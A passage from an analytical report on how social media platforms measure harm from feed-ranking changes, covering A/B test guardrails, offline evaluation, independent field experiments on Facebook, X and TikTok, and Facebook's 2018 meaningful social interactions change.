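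Calibration also assumes that a given score means the same thing everywhere. Xu and colleagues note that among images with the same score for being AI-generated, the share that really are may differ between art and home decor. For many languages, platforms have had no hate speech classifier to calibrate. Pinterest's published examples used categories with prevalences of 1% to 4%, at least 50 times Meta's figure for hate speech, so the method's success with them doesn't show that it would work for much rarer harms.

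### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook tested a ranking change based on a survey that asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported the results from an internal summary that engineers and data scientists had posted that November. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

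A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the news feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company called these visits "sessions", and executives watched the number of them closely. The summary said the results were good apart from the drop in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

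In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook eventually approved the change. Company spokesman Joe Osborne said that Facebook never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

The team changed its design to avoid reducing sessions, so sessions worked as a strict guardrail here. The stronger version did reduce harm by the team's own measure, so weak evidence of benefit doesn't explain the choice. Roose and colleagues do not report the size of either effect, so readers can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large reduction in harm to save a few visits or a small reduction to save many. The survey measure is also flawed, because people might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world. But it covered posts that broke no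 rule, which a prevalence guardrail would not have counted.

### More views and many small increases

Even with perfect labels, a company whose only guardrail is on prevalence can release changes that increase harm, because prevalence is the share of views that are harmful, not the number. On a platform with 10 billion views a day and a prevalence of 0.02%, 2 million views a day are harmful. If a ranking change raises total views by 5% and leaves prevalence unchanged, harmful views also rise by 5%, to 2.1 million, and the change passes any guardrail on prevalence. Another change might raise total views by 20% and harmful views by 10%. Prevalence would fall from 0.02% to about 0.018%, and the team could report an improvement even though harmful views had risen by 200,000 a day. Engagement-optimising changes are especially likely to cause this because they aim to increase views. A guardrail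 on harmful views per user would catch both cases.

Small increases can also add up. If a company releases one change a week and each raises harm by 0.5%, harm rises by about 30% in 52 weeks (1.005⁵² ≈ 1.30). To detect one of these increases in hate speech, starting from Meta's level, a test would need more than 3 billion labelled views per group. With a more realistic sample, perhaps one or two of the 52 tests would show a significant rise, about as many as chance alone would produce. The strict guardrail rule limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because a 1% margin allows a 0.5% increase.

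If a company's platform-wide figures rose by 30%, it couldn't easily separate the effect of its own changes from that of an election or a war. It can do so with a holdout, a group of users who receive none of the year's changes but live through the same events as everyone else. Detecting a 30% difference between the holdout and other users takes only about a million labelled views per group. Pinterest includes its company-wide holdout in its daily prevalence measurements. The comparison measures the total effect of the year's releases, not the effect of each one, so a company would need further tests to know what to reverse.

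### Harm concentrated in few users

Most A/B tests compare averages, and an average can stay the same while some people become much worse off. LinkedIn developed a way to detect this. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a website whose ten users each visit once a day. A new feature doubles the average to two visits a day. Everyone might now visit twice a day, or some people's visits might have more than quadrupled while others come less often.

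To distinguish these outcomes, LinkedIn borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare inequality of income. For a measure x, such as visits per user, it is

> A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean of x

The index is zero when everyone has the same value and rises with inequality. The parameter ε represents how much the company dislikes inequality, and LinkedIn proposed to find it by asking decision-makers to choose between simple hypothetical distributions. With ε at 0.5, the index is 0 for the website where everyone visits twice a day and about 0.26 for a website where four users average 4.4 visits a day and six average 0.4. Someone with that ε would give up to about 26% of all visits to have the rest spread equally.

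LinkedIn applied the index to all of the several thousand experiments it had run over a year. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no effect on the average often still affected some people, and that effects on inequality were often unintended. In a follow-up paper, *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022) examined inequality between groups, such as whether a change affects the balance of men and women among people who post.

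LinkedIn designed the index for things people want more of, so it doesn't transfer directly to harm. Spreading hate speech evenly across all users wouldn't make a feed better. A company measuring harm would want to know how many people see a lot of it. Dobi and colleagues mention user reach, the share of daily users who see at least one rule-breaking post. This measure would rise if harm spread to new people, but not if people who already saw five such posts a day began seeing fifty. A company could also measure the share of users who see more than ten a day.

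Studying only the most exposed users can also require less labelling than studying everyone. Suppose 1% of users account for 1% of all views but half of all views of hate speech. Hate speech then makes up 1% of their views, compared with 0.02% across all users, and the formula gives about 155,000 labelled views per group to detect a 10% rise, rather than 7.8 million. The company has to choose these users by their behaviour before the test, because the ranking change may affect who sees the most hate speech.

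Looking at many subgroups produces false alarms. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes six experiments on Instagram's feed ranking that produced 270 results. At the usual 5% level, about 14 of them would look significant by chance alone. The team therefore decided in advance which metrics would count for each change. This is statistically sound, but a harm that nobody listed beforehand will probably be dismissed as noise. A sensible compromise is to run a second test when a subgroup shows an unexpected result.

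### When the test differs from the full release

A full release can have a different effect from the one an A/B test measured. One reason is that recommender systems usually learn from the behaviour of the treatment and control groups together. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment in which a platform showed the treatment group more recently published content. The algorithm for the control group also learned from the treatment group's activity on that content. If the content is harmful, the control group gets some of the harm too. A change that raises harmful views by 10% in the treatment group and by 4% in the control group will show up in the test as an increase of less than 6%. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, treats its own estimates as lower bounds for this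 reason.

One remedy is to split the creators as well as the viewers, so that each group of viewers sees posts only from its own group of creators. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a short-video platform, giving every group the same ranking so that any difference came from the separation itself. When they kept the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators from 70% to 10%, people spent 12.3% less time on new content from accounts they did not follow. In a smaller group with 2% of creators and viewers, the drop was 29.8%. The effect on the feed as a whole was about a tenth as large. Separation removes the interference, but small groups have a noticeably poorer selection of posts than they would after a release. The prevalence of harmful posts in that selection may also differ from the prevalence in a normal feed.

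It is even harder for a test to capture how creators adapt to a full release, as political parties did after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report a milder case from the gaming platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format had no clear effect in tests before each of two launches, but key metrics improved after both. One plausible reason is that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to fit. Several changes to the ranking objective also had consistently larger effects after release than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and studied benefits rather than harms, but a harm could grow after release in the same way.

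Zheng and Zhao suggest increasing the treatment group in steps, up to half of all users, and checking whether the effect grows. For a harm guardrail, this would mean repeating the measurement at 1%, 10% and 50% of users, and a pass at 1% would justify only expanding the test to 10%. If the measured increase in harm grows with each step, the company should expect a larger increase at full release.

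The measured effect of a change can also shift over time. People may click on something because it is new and lose interest within weeks, or dislike a change at first and get used to it. In the Instagram experiments, each estimate came from a single seven-day period, although the tests ran for 12 to 17 days. Effects can also grow as software learns. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that learned which thumbnail to show for each video. Its benefits grew during the test and again after full release, when the company compared users with a small group that still lacked the feature.

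Companies can try to predict long-term effects from early results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used early data from tests at Netflix to predict their two-month results. The predictions agreed with the later results on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but they were less reliable at identifying beneficial changes. Of the changes that looked beneficial in the early data, 21% did not show a significant long-term benefit, and the method missed 35% of the changes that did. These errors may be tolerable for a streaming service that wants to run more tests, but they would be more worrying for a harm that cannot be undone.

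### Offline evaluation as a substitute

Every A/B test of a harmful change exposes some users to the harm. Companies would like to rely more on offline evaluation because it avoids this exposure and takes hours rather than weeks.

Testing a ranking change on stored records suits some questions about harm quite well. For example, a company can find out whether a new comment weight would lift more hateful posts to the top of people's feeds by labelling only the posts that the old and new rankings would treat differently, which removes much of the noise. But a company can't learn from stored records how people would respond to the new feed, so the Instagram team tested its changes on live users.

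Researchers have begun to check offline estimates against real tests. Guo, Tong and colleagues (*Beyond Raw Engagement*, 2026) used Netflix's logs to estimate how much engagement the company would lose if it removed particular rows of titles from the home page. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in results across 11 A/B tests. The method worked partly because Netflix deliberately shows some users choices outside the normal ranking and records the probability of each choice, so the logs contain evidence about alternatives to that ranking.

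Simulated users have done less well. *UserArena* (2026) compared several simulators with a real A/B test of two rankings on a shopping service. The best reproduced 71% of the real effect on clicks, and others reproduced between 0.4% and 30%. Simulations with the general-purpose models GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna overestimated the effect. Errors this large make a simulator of little use for a guardrail with a margin of 1%.

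Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a company needs to know before it can skip the A/B test. The paper is about products built on language models, but the argument also applies to ranking. The company needs a record of the offline and online effects of past changes of the same kind, because it is not enough for offline scores to agree with human judgment of individual outputs. From this record, it can estimate how likely a new change is to do harm, given its offline score. It releases the change if that probability is low enough, drops it if the change very probably has no benefit, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

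Measurement error can make offline tests look less predictive of online effects than they are. In Schultzberg's worked example, the offline effect explains 60% of the variation in online effects but appears to explain only 24%. The company can correct for this if it knows how noisy its measurements are. Bias in the software that grades the outputs is more dangerous. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and 70% of the old system's answers are good. The old system scores 66%. Only 68% of the new system's answers are good, but its bad answers are more polished and the grader passes 20% of them. The new system scores 67.6%, so it appears better although it is worse. A larger sample would make the scores more precise but would not remove the bias.

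Schultzberg tried the method on 183 past experiments from an archive of tests by the news site Upworthy. The link between offline and online effects was so weak that, under the method, every change would have needed an A/B test. He points out that once a company releases changes without A/B tests, it stops learning whether its offline scores still predict online effects. He proposes A/B testing a random selection of those changes.

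None of these studies checked an offline estimate of harm. Netflix could compare its estimates with 11 good measurements of engagement. To do the same for hate speech, a platform would first need past A/B tests that had measured hate speech precisely, which takes millions of labelled views per test.

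## What independent experiments show about ranking changes

Companies publish few of the test results that their reviewers see, so most public estimates of how ranking affects people come from academics. Some run audits, which compare the posts that two rankings select and can show that a ranking favours hostile posts. Others run field experiments, in which they change people's real feeds and then survey them. Field experiments are needed to find out whether seeing hostile posts changes people.

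### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

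The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17. Participants had chosen to follow the accounts that the chronological tweets came from, so those choices alone can't explain the differences.

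Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (−0.18). In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. A launch review that relied on time spent would therefore have missed users' dissatisfaction with the ranked political tweets.

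Asking users what they want doesn't remove all the hostility. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by these answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they reduced it greatly without showing people more of their own side. A platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so it might do better.

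Two newer audits extend this work. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the values expressed in posts from the X feeds of 715 US users and compared them with how strongly the ranking amplified each post. They attribute the mismatch between the amplified values and users' own stated values to tensions in what people engage with. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with fake accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found that the two kinds of account received different amounts of partisan material. Fake accounts are good for detecting such a skew, but they can't be used to measure whether it changes people's opinions.

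### The 2020 election experiments

The largest field experiments on feed ranking date from the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared participants given a reverse-chronological feed for three months with participants who kept the normal ranking. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers recruited them through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys.

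People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge or on affective polarization (hostility towards supporters of the opposing party).

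A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that this cut political content by nearly 20%, political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, and their polarization did not change significantly. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that they also clicked and reacted less. A reviewer considering a limit on reshares would have to weigh the drop in untrustworthy content against the losses in engagement and news knowledge.

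*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom had political advertisements removed from their feeds for six weeks before the election. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout either.

Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), welcomed the first results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, writing that they added to research showing little evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. The experiments rule out large effects of the kind they measured. They could have detected a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly its average yearly growth in the United States since the late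 1970s.

But like company A/B tests, these experiments changed individual feeds for a limited time while friends and publishers carried on as before. A ranking that everyone has used for a decade could have a much larger effect than the experiments would detect. American polarization was growing long before Facebook existed, though, so this possibility doesn't make social media its main cause.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

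During the chronological feed experiment, Facebook made 63 temporary emergency changes to its normal ranking to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published study had not mentioned these changes. For part of its run, the experiment therefore compared participants with the chronological feed to people using a ranking that Facebook did not normally run.

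This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported that its share was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's ranking reduced people's exposure to misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of news links to track the normal feed over time, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

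A rough calculation suggests how much of the protection was temporary. A little over half of the experiment fell between election day, 3 November, and its end on 23 December. If the emergency measures applied throughout that period and caused the whole 24% drop, then without them the share of untrustworthy content would have been about 32% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the measures were in place for the whole experiment, the figure would be 22%. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that even without the measures the normal feed would have shown less of it than the chronological feed.

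If the emergency measures made Facebook's feed milder than usual, the experiment's finding on polarisation doesn't rule out that the usual feed polarises people more than a chronological one.

The original researchers replied in a letter that *Science* published online with the criticism. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Academics register their plans before an experiment like this one, but the platform can change the ranking partway through without telling them. A company's own staff can look up what else changed during a test, but they still learn little about an ordinary month from a test run during an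 emergency.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the position of one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to rerank people's X feeds without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and the software moved posts that expressed at least four of them.

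The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with their normal feeds, they spent seven days in one of two trials. In one, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for the treatment group, which saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added more of these posts to the feed, and the treatment group saw 23% more of them than the control group.

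The day after the trials ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American polarization. The confidence intervals almost reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result), so the true effects could be much smaller. Together, the trials are stronger evidence than either interval suggests, because they produced opposite effects of similar size.

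Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more of them reported similar increases. The survey after the trials showed no significant difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their figures don't justify concluding so confidently that any loss would be small. In the trial that reduced hostile posts, users reshared 0.46% of posts instead of 0.74%, a drop of more than a third, and liked 4.15% instead of 4.96%. Both differences could be due to chance in a trial of 727 people. But in the other trial, which increased hostile posts, reshares and likes were higher, as one would expect if these posts drive engagement. A platform would want a much larger test before assuming that demoting them doesn't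 reduce engagement.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In most feed experiments, researchers remove algorithmic ranking for people who have used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also study people who were starting to use it, because about a quarter of their participants normally used X's chronological feed in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 US users completed the experiment.

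Switching the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. That part of the experiment had about three times as many people, so it would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or affective polarization.

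Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in hundreds of participants' feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts by political activists. It contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

The accounts people followed help to explain why switching the ranking on had an effect but switching it off did not. In the sample for this measure, 11.7% of people whose ranking was switched on then followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who follows an activist because of the ranking keeps seeing that activist's posts after switching it off. This could also be why the 2020 experiments found no change in attitudes, since their participants already followed accounts that Facebook's ranking had shown them.

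The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in ways that also made them easier to influence. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality. The result also depends on what X's ranking promoted in 2023, and the effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Still, the asymmetry suggests that a company may not be able to undo the effects of a ranking change by reversing it.

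### When the recommender learns from the intervention

A temporary change can also have lasting effects because the software learns from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign to reduce late-night use of one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For just over a week, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed, so it altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day.

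The researchers compared 100,000 users in a bonus campaign with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the bonus ended, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The paper's explanation is that if the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any and so collects little data to correct the error. The campaign put one of these videos in the person's feed. Watching it gave the recommender evidence of their interest, so it recommended related videos and continued to do so after the campaign.

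The evidence for the increase in use is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because the researchers did not observe the model's updates directly. They did find that the mix of videos in users' feeds changed for weeks. Categories that celebrity fans had tended to watch took up a larger share, and news and books a smaller one. Live-streaming, which this recommender did not control, was unaffected. But the share of games videos grew by 3.9% during the campaign and the share of celebrity entertainment by only 1.5%, which is hard to explain if the updates mainly reflected an interest in celebrities. The videos may also have made some people more interested in the app in general.

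### Why attitudes changed in only some experiments

All of these field experiments changed what people saw, often by a lot. Whether their attitudes also changed probably depended on several features of the design. The browser extension removed most hostile posts from people's feeds, while Facebook's chronological feed reduced incivility but added political content, and those two effects may have offset each other. Political content also made up about a third of the X feeds in the extension study, which excluded people who saw little of it, but only about a seventh of Facebook feeds in 2020.

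The choice of survey question also mattered, because an opinion about a current criminal investigation is easier to shift than loyalty to a party. The seven-week experiment on X and the Facebook experiment had similar results on affective polarization, but the extension study's result differed. It surveyed people the day after a week of treatment, so its effect may have been real but brief. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

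### What a company test would have caught

A two-week company test would have caught the changes in exposure if someone had labelled the posts, and could have caught the rise in anger with surveys in the feed. Detecting a change in warmth towards the other party takes more people, but still a practical number. Judging by the margin of error in the extension study, about 23,000 people would need to complete the surveys for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a degree. That is far fewer than the millions of labelled views needed to detect a modest rise in hate speech.

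The test might have missed the shift in political opinions on X, which the researchers measured only after seven weeks. The accounts people followed could have been an early sign, since a platform records every new follow and can compare the groups' follows after a few days.

Any test that tracked late-night use would have shown the sleep campaign's effect immediately. A team that tracked only total use would have seen a 2% gain and probably called it a success. Even a team that noticed the problem might have expected it to end with the campaign. It would have learned otherwise only if it had kept comparing the two groups for weeks after removing the bonus.

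Like company tests, these experiments can't measure how creators adapt to a ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that if people have learned to write angrier tweets, those tweets appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing chronological and ranked feeds misses that part of the harm.

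## Facebook's 2018 change to reward meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook began optimising its News Feed for a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which awarded points for comments, reactions, reshares and messages. Within about a year, publishers and political parties were telling the company that the new ranking pushed them towards more divisive posts. Leaked documents cover this ranking change in more detail than any other, from the design of the points system to Facebook's attempts to fix it.

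Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to improve wellbeing. Facebook would favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from businesses, brands and the media. He said that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018). In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, likewise described a shift from consuming media alone to connecting with people. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and some measures of engagement to fall.

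Staff discussed another reason for the change among themselves. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause of the decline, but they suspected the growing amount of video and other professional material.

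Facebook's wellbeing aim may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee said Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Improving wellbeing and keeping users were compatible aims as long as people valued the interactions Facebook encouraged.

### Choosing the points

News Feed's managers adopted the new goal in November 2017. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* cites an internal note of 21 December in which staff said they had put the first version together in just over a month. They had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw resharing as between the resharer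 and the resharer's friends.

Staff also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The points therefore partly measured how well an interaction kept people posting, the activity Facebook was afraid of losing. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because staff did not appear to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

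In the first half of 2018, Facebook's ranking gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A hostile comment such as "You are a disgrace to this country" would therefore qualify, while "So happy for you" would be too short. Accounts differ on event RSVPs, with Metz giving 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz giving 30 for a significant RSVP.

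The effect is easy to see with two invented posts, a holiday photo and an attack on a politician:

| Interaction | Points each | Holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 40 likes: 40 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | none: 0 | 20 reactions: 100 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 comments: 60 | 15 comments: 450 |
| Total | | 260 | 590 |

The attack drew only 75 interactions, compared with 202 for the photo, but scored more than twice as many points, mostly from comments. The ranking software uses predictions rather than final totals, so if 1,000 people saw each post, it would compare about 0.26 points per viewer for the photo with 0.59 for the attack.

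Facebook also multiplied a post's points according to how close the people interacting were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers had reacted to the attack, its score would have fallen from 590 points to 177, well below the score of a photo that friends had liked. The multipliers lowered the scores of posts that strangers argued over, but gave no such protection when the argument was between friends.

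A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said the company had based it on significant research and had run three tests before launch, each applying the points at a different strength to a subset of users. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change of this size needed thousands of different tests. The choice of measurements matters more than the number of tests, because three large tests could have shown how strongly to apply the points but would have revealed a rise in hostile posts only if staff had looked for one. Facebook has not published the results.

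In late 2017, at least one Facebook employee asked colleagues on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. The employee pointed out that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a political fight would get angry reactions and more distribution. Colleagues replied that this could happen, but that the company was working hard against posts that bait people into engaging.

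It's hard to know how much that exchange mattered inside the company. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity employee warned that many of the leaked posts were offhand remarks by people with no part in the decision. The question shows that someone could foresee the problem before launch, but it isn't evidence that decision-makers heard a formal warning and overruled it.

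### The first year's results

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances, which supported Zuckerberg's original argument. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

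The accounts disagree about whether people spent less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz write that they did, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a research note from November 2019 in which staff listed time spent looking at the News Feed, along with revenue, among the measures that MSI had increased. The accounts may rely on different tests, or one figure may cover the whole app and the other only the feed. If time spent did rise over the year, the drop Zuckerberg had predicted was at most temporary.

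In the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Engagement and satisfaction diverged, as they did for political posts in the Twitter audit five years later.

The results also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. Staff concluded that they could recover the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos, and by the end of September, about five months later, they had identified 11 countries for a mixture of the two. Complaints about divisive posts reached the company that autumn, but it did not broadly limit the part of the formula that staff blamed until the spring of 2020. The response to divisiveness was slower partly because divisiveness is much harder to measure than daily use, but also because every product team had a reason to fix a loss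 of users.

### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care had trouble reaching people. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

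Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Facebook's staff were therefore right to check his claim against their own data. In a memo that November, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This supports Peretti's description of the incentive but does not fully support his explanation. A story about race may attract both clicks and hostile comments because of its subject, so the ranking may contribute less than the correlation suggests.

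The best-known evidence that political parties adapted to the change comes from Poland. Facebook researchers who had spoken to European parties reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from half positive and half negative posts to 80% negative. The team said it did this because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but ended up using them because they got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had also shifted their policy positions.

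Politicians have a reason to blame software for their own attacks, so outside data is useful. Stars and Stripes (2021) carried an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, who had met the Facebook team in Warsaw. He found that negative posts by the major Polish parties were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before, which matches the politicians' complaint. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018.

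Batorski studied only official pages, but much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. For instance, Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account. The Polish evidence that the rewards for negative posts grew is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence of how far parties changed their behaviour in response. The 80% figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own posts.

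A new ranking can also help some parties more than others even if none of them changes its approach. The far-right Confederation party, which formed in late 2018, told reporters that it was good at emotional messages and credited Facebook with about 70% of its success. The left-wing party Razem tried short videos and posting in groups, but these had little effect, and it found that its posts spread only when they quoted something stupid an opponent had said.

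US Republicans suspected that Facebook had designed the change against them. Party leaders complained to the company in June 2018, and Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, said the word "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative posts. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a study of local party pages from 2016 to 2021, which suggests the change helped local Republican parties. Engagement with their pages rose sharply on Facebook in the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. The researchers thought ranking changes might have doubled the total shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democratic parties posted more often.

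Meta called this "implausible". It said MSI had reduced the amount of public content, including posts by parties, and that the rise coincided with a divisive election. The first point does little to rebut the claim, because a ranking can show people fewer party posts overall and still favour the angriest of those that remain. The election is a better objection. The comparison with Twitter partly answers it, since Twitter users lived through the same campaign, but the two sites have different users. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, acknowledged that nobody could establish the cause without access to the actual algorithm.

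### Downstream MSI and the limits on repairing it

Facebook's data scientists came to see reshares as the main problem. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A formula that rewards reshares spreads such posts further, though people might reshare them under any ranking. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author.

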